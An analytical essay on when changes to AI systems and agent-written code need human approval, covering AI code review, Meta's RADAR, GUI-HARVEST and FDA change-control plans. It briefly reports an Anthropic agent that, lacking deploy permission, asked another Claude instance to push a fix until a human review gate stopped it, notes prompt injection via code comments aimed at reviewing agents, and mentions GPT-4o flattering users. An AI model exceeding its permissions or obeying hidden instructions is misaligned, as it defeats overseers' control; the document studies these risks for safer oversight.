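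For a quick rollback to help, somebody must also notice the problem, and the harm must be reversible. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and OpenAI took days to see clearly that its GPT-4o update flattered users. The shop's assistant could do worse on both counts. If it wrongly tells a customer that a coat is past its return date, the customer may just keep the coat. No alarm would sound and the day's figures would look normal, so a faulty version could stay in use for months.

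### More changes than people can read

A newer argument for automatic promotion is the volume of changes. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged an average of around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure looks like a peak, since the company's chart, reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic also moved from pull requests to a new kind of change request during the rise, so the earlier and later changes may differ in size.

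Even with those corrections, there are too many changes for people to review each one. At five minutes per change, reviewing 2,500 changes would take 26 people a full eight-hour day. Reviewing 17,000 would take 177 people, and 30,000 would take more than 300. Five minutes also isn't long to understand a change that somebody else's agent wrote.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026), writing with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. They think it is better to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it. The team, which builds Anthropic's coding agent, wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It watches whether reversals or incidents rise as a result, since time saved on review is no gain if people then spend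 it on repairs.

The team's numbers look good so far. Between June and September, the number of pull requests it merged grew to over twice the earlier level, and the share it later reverted dropped by over 40 percent. The total number reverted may still have risen, since doubling the merges and cutting the share by 40 percent would mean 20 percent more reverted pull requests. The figures also leave out faults that nobody found. And the team changed many other things in those months, including the depth of its automated review, so the figures can't isolate the effect of having fewer people involved. The team still requires human approval for changes it considers risky.

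A high volume of changes stops people from examining them all, but it doesn't make the unexamined ones safe, and an organisation can respond by merging less. Merging a change is also separate from making it live. Anthropic puts Claude Code's changes behind flags, tries them on its own employees and then releases them gradually, so a person could decide at one of the later steps without reading thousands of pull requests. Most organisations have fewer changes to review. If a coding agent writes 20 prompts for the shop's assistant and two pass the tests, somebody has to consider only those two.

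### Monperrus's case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm makes the more radical argument that human code review is now redundant for most changes and that agents should replace it. He offers no new experiment and uses existing studies to support three claims.

Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost. He takes those goals from Bird and Bacchelli's study at Microsoft: finding defects, keeping to standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. A human reviewer reads the altered lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests, then write a fix and run it, at any hour. As evidence that agents are capable enough, he cites their progress on SWE-bench, from solving about 1.7 percent of tasks to more than 70 percent by late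 2025, and studies that rate AI review comments as comparable with those of trained people.

SWE-bench is weak evidence for this case, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed its tests. Fixing a fault that a user has reported is also easier in one respect than reviewing a change, because nobody has told the reviewer that there is a fault. But models keep improving, and the argument from their capability will probably hold up best.

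The second claim is that human review of agents' code gives false assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it because real scrutiny would take too long. As agents write more code, the queue grows and reviewers check each change less carefully. The two maintainers in Qi and colleagues' study who merged an 85-fold speed-up without reporting a measurement fit this description. Monperrus's evidence is weaker than his wording, since he supports the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code with a 2015 paper on reviews at Microsoft, which predates coding agents.

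The claim is also hard to reconcile with his recommendations. He keeps human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. If human review of agents' code were worthless in itself, it would be worthless there too. He could reasonably answer that people review well when they have few changes and enough time. But that would mean overload causes the false assurance, and the remedy for overload is fewer and better sign-offs.

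Thirdly, Monperrus holds that the costs have flipped. He puts review at 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours in large organisations, with waits that often exceed a day, and argues that these costs stay constant while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. He writes that the crossover has already happened but does not calculate it. A rough calculation shows what it depends on. Human review is worth its cost when

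p × h × C > r

where p is the chance that a change is bad despite passing every other check, h is the chance that the reviewer stops a bad one, C is what the bad change would cost in use, and r is the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose that a review costs £20, that one change in 100 is bad and that the reviewer catches 30 percent of the bad ones. Review then pays only if a bad change would cost more than £20 / (0.01 × 0.3), or about £6,700. For a new greeting in the shop's assistant it plainly doesn't. For a new limit on refunds it easily could. If agents halve the number of bad changes that reach the reviewer, the threshold doubles, which is Monperrus's point. But C varies between changes by far more than a factor of two, and better agents don't reduce it.

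Monperrus would also keep people involved in changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". Such changes may be few in ordinary code, but there could be many in AI systems, because much of what counts as a good answer has never been written down. For example, the support staff may know only from habit how generous the shop's assistant should be to a customer whose parcel arrived broken.

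### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

The whole proposal depends on what Monperrus calls "an independent agent" reviewing the code that another agent wrote. Suppose that each AI reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. If the misses are independent, three reviewers together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Now suppose that the reviewers are copies of one model, and that half of each reviewer's misses, or 10 percent of all faults, are of a kind that no copy can recognise. Three copies then miss slightly more than 10 percent of faults, and thirty would still miss 10 percent.

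The real position may be worse than this, because a model that checks its own code removes the mistakes it can detect. The mistakes left for review are disproportionately ones it can't detect, and a reviewer built on the same model has to find those.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, is more confident. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton writes that several review agents with narrow tasks examine every pull request and "do not share biases and blindspots". Different instructions and separate contexts should reduce some shared errors. An agent that looks only for leaked personal data won't get distracted by style, and it hasn't read the author's reasons for thinking the code is safe. But the instructions don't change what the underlying model knows, and Clinton doesn't report how often the agents miss the same thing.

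For the system as a whole, Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. He also reports that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service, which is worthwhile but means they would have missed about two thirds. Clinton also cites Intercom, which makes customer-service software and automatically approves 19 percent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35 percent. Since people presumably still approve the other 81 percent, this is evidence for automating approval of selected pull requests.

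Monperrus concedes that models of the same family may have correlated blind spots in writing and reviewing. He proposes using specialised models for security and requiring agreement among several agents, possibly built on different models. Given the arithmetic above, it matters a good deal that he only suggests different models and doesn't require them.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) illustrates what a different model can add to code review. It covers five weeks of one developer's logs, in which models from other companies reviewed code after Claude had reviewed it. In 45 of the 51 second reviews, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug, in an online shop's code, counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

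These figures can't measure shared blind spots. Some code changed between the two reviews, a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious finds, and a small model extracted the counts from the logs, as paddo says. The larger problem is that nobody ran Claude a second time on the same changes. A fresh review by the same model might have found many of those bugs too, in which case the benefit came from looking twice. The same post's results on writing code are more telling. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no model from any company passed, so even a panel of models from different companies can share a blind spot.

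AI reviewers also fail in ways that have nothing to do with the code's author. The episodes that the Claude Code team disclosed include a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers as finding AI review very effective but sometimes "myopic", so people had to steer Claude away from elaborate defences against hypothetical problems. A hostile contributor can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack with no complete defence.

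Two agents meant to check each other can also cooperate instead. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that diagnosed incidents but had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance, which could write code, and asked it on its own initiative to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt, and the reviewer didn't need to be a better programmer than Claude to be useful there. Anthropic now sets its limits by what each agent can access, including which other agents it can reach.

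Human reviewers share blind spots too, and a person who reads only an AI reviewer's summary inherits the AI's blind spots. A second model from another company is cheap for the shop and probably worth adding whether or not anyone signs off. But it can't supply knowledge that neither model has, such as the support staff's unwritten habits.

### Promotion by formula in GUI-HARVEST

Agents that modify themselves are where automatic promotion is most at home, since the loop stops whenever it has to wait for a person. A recent system spells out its rule in full. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, improve agents that operate desktop programs by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The system rewrites only the harness. Claude Sonnet 5 studies failed runs, groups similar failures, edits the code and records in advance how the agent's behaviour should change. The candidate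 becomes the current version exactly when

Promote = L0 ∧ L1 ∧ HardGate ∧ SoftGate

The sign ∧ means "and", so a candidate that fails any term is not promoted. L0 checks that the edit changes only permitted files, stays within a size limit and follows the programming language's rules. L1 runs unit tests and a brief trial to confirm that the program starts and its parts still work together.

The hard gate tests performance. The agent attempts 80 search tasks and 80 validation tasks, three times each. The editor may study failures on the search tasks, but the optimiser receives only the average score on the validation tasks. To pass the gate, the candidate's average score must be at least as high as the current version's on each set and higher on at least one.

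The soft gate, which is compulsory despite its name, tests whether the change worked as predicted. In one task, the agent had to rename a browser profile. It typed the right name but sometimes failed because it declared the job finished while the field was still open for editing. An editor might predict that, after a repair, the agent will close the field before declaring the job finished. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the new runs with the prediction, using a separate session for each task, and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". Every prediction needs more supporting verdicts than contradicting ones.

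The loop improved the performance of all six models Yang and colleagues tried, by between 1.5 and 10.2 percentage points on 201 further tasks kept sealed until the end. When they removed the soft gate for one model, its gain on the sealed tasks fell from 10.2 to 6.3 points, although that is a single comparison. All six models gained more on the search tasks, which were used to build the harness, than on the sealed ones. GPT-5 gained 13.8 points on the search tasks and 5.5 on the sealed tasks, so anyone judging its harness by the search tasks alone would have expected more than twice the improvement seen on the sealed ones.

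The hard gate also lets some candidates through by luck. Depending on the model, between 11.8 and 20.4 percent of tasks switched between failure and at least partial success across three runs of the same harness. A candidate with no real effect has about an even chance of matching or beating the current version on each set, so it passes the hard gate roughly one time in four, and the editor has up to five attempts per round. PACE would limit each such candidate's chance of passing to 5 percent. The soft gate presumably stops some of these lucky candidates, but its judge is the same model that wrote the edit. If Claude Sonnet 5 misreads a certain kind of window, it may do so both when making the prediction and when checking it. The damage is limited because the hard gate's scores come from the benchmark's own programs, which the editor can't alter.

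Like PACE, the four-term formula sets no separate limit on new failures at tasks the agent used to complete. The scores record whether a task ended in the right state, so a careless route to that state might not lower them. Several of the promoted harnesses use code instead of mouse clicks for repetitive work, which is faster and lets the agent alter many files at once. No term in the formula measures whether the computer's owner would want that.

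Across the six models, the loop evaluated 106 candidates and promoted 28. A person could have read 28 edits, so a better reason than volume for leaving people out is that every run started from a clean copy of a virtual machine, and a bad promotion wasted only computing time. If the shop's staff installed one of these harnesses on their own computers and let it keep rewriting itself, a bad promotion could overwrite their order records, yet the formula's result would be the same as before.

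## Deciding which changes a person must approve

To sort changes by more than their test scores, a team has to consider what damage a change could do once live and how much of it the team could undo. The team can do most of this when the pull request opens, before a good test score makes anyone optimistic about the change.

### Five questions for sorting changes

The questions work best in this order, because a clear answer to an early one can settle the matter.

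1. *Does the change touch the tests, the permissions or the approval rules?* If so, a person other than the author decides, however small the change looks.
2. *How much harm could it do?* The answer depends on what the changed part can reach, and hardly at all on how many lines changed. If even the worst plausible result is trivial, software can promote the change.
3. *Would a rollback undo the harm?* If serious harm would remain, a person decides.
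4. *How soon would somebody notice?* If the rollout would finish before the harm showed, a gradual release gives little protection, and a person decides.
5. *How well do the tests cover what the change alters?* Where they are thin, the team writes the missing test or sends the change to a person.

A change that gets past all five can go live automatically.

The tests and approval rules come first because the other answers depend on them. Deleting the test questions about returns harms no customer that day, but every later version then faces a weaker test. Restoring the questions doesn't recall the faulty versions that passed in the meantime. Teams that automate approval seem to have recognised this. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a team that classifies changes with a script and treats changes to that script as high-risk, so only a person can approve a new definition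 of "high-risk". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges many changes with no human review, but blocks automated jobs with "test" in their names.

The second question is harder to answer for AI systems than for ordinary software, because one line in a prompt can affect every response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about worse responses to three changes: a different default amount of reasoning, a caching optimisation that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system prompt edit meant to make the model less wordy. Anthropic spent about a month investigating the complaints. None of the three changes sounds dangerous, and the harm was slow to appear, so asking the fourth question might have caught what the second missed.

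For the online shop's assistant, the sorting might come out like this:

| Change | Possible harm | Would rollback undo it? | When would it show? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New greeting | Awkward tone | Yes | Same day | Automatic |
| Faster delivery lookup, well tested | Wrong dates | Mostly | Within hours | Automatic, released gradually |
| New returns advice | Customers keep goods they could return | No | Perhaps never | One person |
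| Higher refund limit | Overpayment | No | When staff check the accounts | One person |
| Routine retraining | A shift in any answer | Partly | Days or weeks | One person, before release to all customers |
| Fewer test questions | Later faults pass | No | After a later failure | One person other than the author |

### Knight Capital and the limits of rollback

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, described the causes in an October 2013 order. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers.

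A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened, flagged orders that reached this server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made about four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too. The old version had been safe only while no order carried the flag. A rollback can't restore the conditions in which the earlier software worked. The shop could run into the same problem if it went back to last month's prompt after the warehouse had changed its returns codes.

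The case supports having a second person, but what that person checks matters a great deal. A reviewer reading the new code might have objected to reusing the flag, but the immediate mistake came later, during installation. The SEC found that no second technician had checked the installation and that Knight had no written procedure requiring it. A script could have compared the eight servers just as well. Knight's systems also sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When a team answers the fourth question, it should count from when someone able to act would see the problem.

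### The expected-loss rule

The comparison applied earlier to Monperrus's case against human review needs two refinements here. It should count only the loss that a rollback cannot recover, L, and it should include the cost of delay, D. If p is again the chance that a passing change is harmful, c the share of harmful changes that the reviewer stops and R the cost of the review, then review cuts the expected loss from p × L to p × (1 − c) × L. A person should decide when

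p × c × L > R + D

Suppose the shop raises the assistant's refund limit, and a mistake in the change would make the assistant overpay by $4,000 an hour. If staff notice only when they check the accounts 12.5 hours later, L is $50,000. If p is 1 percent and c is 30 percent, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.3 × $50,000, or $150. Review and delay cost $100 in total, so review is worthwhile.

Suppose the shop adds an alarm that stops refunds after 75 minutes of unusual payments. L falls to $5,000 and review saves only $15, so the shop should drop the review. The alarm also cuts the expected loss without review from $500 to $50, saving $450 per change, three times what the reviewer saved. Before adding an approver, a team should check whether it could make the harm smaller or easier to notice.

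The result depends heavily on c, the share of harmful changes the reviewer stops. If c is only 5 percent, review saves $25 even when L is $50,000, and L would have to reach $200,000 to justify the review. Few teams know their own c, but they can measure it by planting faulty changes among the real ones.

Gradual release doesn't always lower L, because a fault that affects fewer customers can take longer to detect. If staff check the accounts at a fixed time each morning, releasing the new limit to 1 percent of customers cuts the overpayments made before the check to about a hundredth. But if an alarm sounds only after 50 suspicious refunds, those refunds take about a hundred times as long to accumulate, and the loss by then is the same.

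The rule also applies to AI reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* put the cost of an AI review at $15 to $25 in March 2026. At $20 and the same 30 percent catch rate, an AI review is worth its cost at a fifth of the loss that would justify a human review. If the AI reviewer first stops 30 percent of harmful changes, the chance that a remaining change is harmful falls to about 0.7 percent. A person who catches 30 percent of the remaining harmful changes then saves about $105 on the refund limit, barely more than the human review costs. If the person tends to miss the same faults as the AI, human review is no longer worth its cost even for the refund limit.

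Sometimes the cost of delay is enough to determine whether a change should wait for approval. If a change corrects advice that is costing a shop's customers $60 an hour, holding it for 12 hours until the reviewer arrives costs them $720. The shop would do better to have someone on call who can review the change within minutes, or to release it at once and review it in the morning.

### What the rule leaves out

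Teams tend to estimate L from past incidents, which may not include the worst kind. Suppose a harmful change usually costs $5,000, but one in 1,000 costs $50 million. The average is then about $55,000, enough to justify review in the example above. A team looking back over 50 incidents would have a 95 percent chance of finding no $50 million incident, in which case it would estimate L at $5,000 and stop reviewing.

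Even a correct average is a poor guide to a loss that could end the company, because a bankrupt firm can't make up the loss on later changes. For any change that could lose as much as Knight did, the team needs a limit that holds even if the reviewer is wrong, such as a cap on total refunds per hour. Review can still be well worth its cost for these changes. If one installation in 10,000 went as badly as Knight's and a second technician caught 30 percent of such mistakes, each check would save an average of $13,800.

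The rule also leaves out the good changes that reviewers refuse. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of good changes, each worth $1,000 to the shop. This adds about $49.50 to the average cost of a review, which cancels nearly all of the $50 gain in the first refund example. The real rate may be higher than 5 percent, since the maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged.

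The rule also doesn't distinguish between a loss to the shop and a loss to its customers. If bad advice leads a customer to keep an unwanted coat, the shop loses nothing and may even avoid a refund. L has to include customers' losses, or the shop will save money on review at their expense. Some decisions also need a person who is accountable for them, whatever the result of the calculation, and the law sometimes requires one.

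Because of these gaps, and because p is often little better than a guess, the rule works better for ranking changes than for deciding close cases. Getting p wrong by a factor of two matters little when one change could cost $500 and another $5 million.

### How Meta estimates the risk of a change

Meta, the owner of Facebook, estimates something close to p with a machine-learning model that scores every code change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. As an example of the model's accuracy, Adams and colleagues mention flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents.

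That would make sorting very worthwhile. Suppose reviewers stop 30 percent of the harmful changes they read. If they read every change, they stop 30 percent of all harmful changes. If they read only the flagged tenth, which contains 60 percent of the harmful changes, they stop 18 percent (0.6 × 0.3) with a tenth of the work. If the lighter load lets them read carefully enough to stop 50 percent of the harmful changes they read, they again stop 30 percent of the total.

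Meta's RADAR system can merge a change written by an AI agent without a person's approval if the change passes three checks. First, fixed rules exclude, among other things, open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. Second, the change's risk score must be low enough. For agent jobs with a good record, the safest 50 percent of changes qualify, and for most others the safest 20 percent. Third, an AI reviewer must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that passes all three checks then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

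To qualify, each kind of agent job must also have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and had few changes reverted or rejected. Meta can permanently block a job that has caused an incident. For code written by employees, the default threshold is much stricter, at the safest 5 percent, but an intermediate option lets the author merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards. This removes nearly all the delay of human review. It suits changes whose harm a team can reverse, but would not suit a change to the shop's refund limit.

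RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that teams reverted these changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. These ratios provide little evidence about whether removing the human reviewer was safe, because RADAR is designed to select safe changes. In the example of the score's accuracy, a change in the flagged tenth is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as a change in the rest. The low-risk group would have had a lower incident rate even if nobody had reviewed either group. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

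A footnote gives more direct evidence about the value of a reviewer. Experts at Meta examined each production incident and seem to have concluded, though the wording is awkward, that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would put c near zero for these changes. The experts were judging in hindsight, and presumably from a small number of incidents, but their conclusion fits the way the changes were selected, since a person may have little to add when a change is simple enough for software to recognise as safe.

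### The Claude Code team's layers

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses human approval as one of several checks. In October 2026, Wang described a process that starts before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first agent's conversation.

Once the pull request is open, required checks cover the code's style, its behaviour on different platforms and its packaging, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the findings that pass the vote appear in order of severity. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

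Next, a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. paddo lists the files for billing, the automatic updater and the test configuration, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. This choice makes sense under the five questions because a billing error takes customers' money, a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own repair, and the test files protect everything else.

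After approval, a merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the shared code and runs the checks again, in case something else has changed. The change then goes live behind a flag and in stages, reaching users of the latest version before those on the stable one. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can switch off the flag or revert the change.

The classifier is the important step here, because reviewers can't stop a harmful change that it wrongly exempts from human review. The share of harmful changes that people stop is therefore the share that the classifier sends to them multiplied by c, the fraction of those that they catch. The team has not published either number.

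The team doubled its merges and the share it reverted fell by more than 40 percent, but there was no comparison group, so a different mix of changes could explain the fall. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 3 percent of them, or 30. Its agents then add 1,000 trivial changes, and the team reverts 0.5 percent of those, or five. It has now reverted 35 of 2,000 changes, or 1.75 percent. The share has fallen by about 42 percent, although neither kind of change has improved. Flags could also lower the share, since the team may switch off a faulty function instead of reverting the code.

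The figures make it unlikely that the new process caused many obvious failures, but they can't show whether a person would have caught more. InfoQ also notes that the team admits the process still lacks a control, so even its builders regard it as unfinished.

The team could learn more by sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes that don't require a person's approval. If 1,000 such reviews led to three justified refusals, p × c for that group would be about 0.3 percent, an estimate the expected-loss rule needs. Anthropic's security staff do something similar. Clinton reports that people review a sample of automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A weighted sample reveals problems faster than a random one, but the team has to correct for the weighting before it can estimate how often automated approvals are wrong. Anthropic also starts new AI reviewers in "shadow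 mode", in which they post comments for people to approve until people trust them.

### Sorting by author

A simpler policy would require a person to approve any change that an AI helped to write. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the report, saying that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. The report is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code caused the outages, and it would be wrong to cite the requirement as settled Amazon policy.

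The reported rule does little to sort changes when AI writes most of the code. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code, so nearly every change that team makes would go to a senior engineer, including new greetings and spelling corrections. Meta also considers where a change came from, but its approach seems better because it uses the record of the particular job that produced the change, which gives reviewers more information than the fact that an AI was involved.

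A senior engineer may well have a higher c, but also costs more per hour and has less time. For the shop's returns advice, an experienced support agent might catch more than any engineer, senior or junior.

### Approval by file path in Copilot and Claude

Sorting changes by file is easier to automate than sorting them by possible harm, because release tools can detect which files a change touches. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, added this kind of control to its AI reviewer, Copilot, in September 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment does not count as an approval. Administrators can switch on approvals, which are off by default, and Copilot's approval can then count towards the required number. Administrators of a repository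 (one project's store of code) can also choose which files Copilot may approve. New edits cancel its approval, as they would a person's.

Anthropic also moved toward letting AI approve changes. In March 2026, its Code Review product left approval to people. By late November, Claude could approve changes through Claude Approvals, part of a product that Anthropic launched in beta that week (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

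Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a more detailed system than Copilot's. A team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to particular files and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the team must follow the strictest. Rules can also depend on the number of changed lines, who opened the pull request, or a model's judgement of how risky the change is. The tool reads the policy from the main version of the shared code, so a pull request that loosens the policy still has to satisfy the old one. A team can use an "observe" mode to see what its policy would decide before enforcing it.

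The shop could require two people for the refund code and none for greetings. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule requiring two may mean the author and one colleague, and a rule requiring one may mean only the author. If the rule requires nobody, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone having looked at it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or AI has reviewed. Anthropic lists all these cases in its documentation and adds that GitHub may count Claude's approval as the one approval GitHub's own rules require.

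The two products therefore differ mainly in where the team sets the requirement for human approval. Copilot's setting controls which files the AI may approve, and the team relies on GitHub's existing rules to involve a person. Claude Approvals can directly set how many people must approve, but its check blocks a merge only if the team makes it a required check in GitHub.

Approval rules based on file paths suit ordinary code better than AI systems. If the shop keeps its greeting, advice on returns and refund instructions in one prompt file, a rule for that file treats all three alike. Splitting the prompt into separate files helps, although a sentence in the greeting can still change how the model interprets the refund instructions. Having a model judge the risk of each change can catch some of what path rules miss, but changes whose risks the model doesn't recognise may then skip approval.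 Scheduled retraining changes no files, so neither method would require a person to approve the shop's new model.

### Approving the idea before the code

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has a person review proposed changes much earlier, before any code is written. *AgentX* (2026), by the company's AgentX Team, describes a group of AI agents that propose, write and test changes to the video recommendation system. One agent drafts ideas and checks them against past experiments, available data and the limits of the existing software. A person then approves, revises, defers or rejects the ideas on its shortlist. Another agent writes the code for approved ideas, following a plan that sets out the intended behaviour, the expected effect on the metrics and the limits the change must respect.

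This saves a lot of reading, because a reviewer can judge a short proposal much faster than the resulting code, and the agents turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready for launch in three weeks. The reviewer also decides before good results can make a change harder to reject. The company reports that the launches increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561 percent. Someone reading a proposal could object that users might not want to spend more time there, which an experiment measuring time in the app would not show.

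But a person who approves an idea can't catch mistakes in carrying it out. *AgentX* describes an agent that invented a plausible name for a data field. The code looked reasonable but would have read invalid or unintended data. Kuaishou relies on other controls for such errors, including automatic field-name look-up, switches that leave new functions off by default, a small initial release and a review before production. In the expected-loss rule, c for the early approval might be high for bad ideas but is zero for bad code, so a team needs to know which of the two causes most of its losses.

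People can also review a change after its release. Kuaishou blocks a change if an experiment shows a severe decline in a protected metric. If the decline is moderate, a person decides whether the benefit is large enough to allow the change anyway. This uses people's time well, as long as the harm appears in a metric somebody thought to protect.

Kuaishou's agents also rewrite their own instructions, and the company lets these changes go live automatically. The system runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks. It adopts the new ones if their score rises by more than a set amount and they pass a safety check, which includes keeping the requirements for human review. In the published example, five rounds raised the score from about 75 to 98 percent. Those instructions were for the agent that drafts the ideas, so the system changed what the human reviewer would see without human approval.

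## Approving a rule for future changes in advance

People at Kuaishou made the decision about their agents' new instructions in advance, when they set the conditions for adopting them. An organisation can make such a decision much more carefully. It can write a rule that states which changes the team may make, how the team will test each one and what result each must reach, and then have the rule examined by someone with the authority to reject it. Changes that fall within the rule need no new approval, and all other changes still go to a person.

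Approving a rule in advance serves part of the purpose of sign-off, because someone is accountable for the rule, but only if the changes it covers are similar. The differences stay small if, for example, the rule covers only retraining the online shop's assistant on each week's conversations, with the same prompt and tools. Allowing any change that scores higher would amount to automatic promotion.

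### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed arrangement of this kind for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law made an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan should contain, and the current version, from August 2025, keeps them.

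The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make the changes, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether all hospitals will get the same update. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type and accepting images from another make of scanner.

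The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users. Developers may not use the test data while building the new version. The protocol sets the pass criteria and statistical tests beforehand, and if the new version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure lay outside the plan. Retesting is reasonable when a scanner was broken, but a team that can always find a reason to retest gives every bad version another chance to pass by luck.

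In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer compares the original device with a version containing each change on its own, and weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer also describes how the changes affect one another and what they would do together. A plan with three optional changes allows eight versions of the device, counting the original. A plan with ten allows 1,024, which is too many for anyone to examine and a good reason to keep plans short.

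The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it.

An authorised plan removes the FDA's decision on each update but not the manufacturer's, so these plans are a weaker precedent for removing people altogether than they first appear. The FDA notes that its quality-system rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes to a device. It scheduled an international standard to replace most of those rules in February 2026, and describes the two sets of requirements as substantially similar. Under many plans, then, someone at the company presumably still approves each update. However, the FDA will also consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that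 manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if the software's *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

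The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new version detects at least 88 percent of emergencies. If the new version detects 360 out of 400, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 87 percent, so the version fails. If it detects 900 out of 1,000, the lower end of the interval is about 88.1 percent, so the version passes. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version without asking the FDA.

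Suppose a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This could be very valuable, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can offer the device for that purpose.

### Where a plan stops

The FDA's other examples show how narrowly it reads a plan. In one, the plan lets the manufacturer of software that analyses skin lesions add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum. The manufacturer would need a new authorisation to use a thermographic camera, or to offer the software to patients instead of clinicians. In another, a manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers in the test data by a different method from the one in the protocol. This also requires a new authorisation, because the FDA approved the change and the method together.

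A manufacturer can't use a plan to change a device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation too, so the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark on its own after a disappointing test. A team that copies this arrangement should first copy the requirement for new approval when the plan changes, because the plan offers little protection if the team can rewrite it alone.

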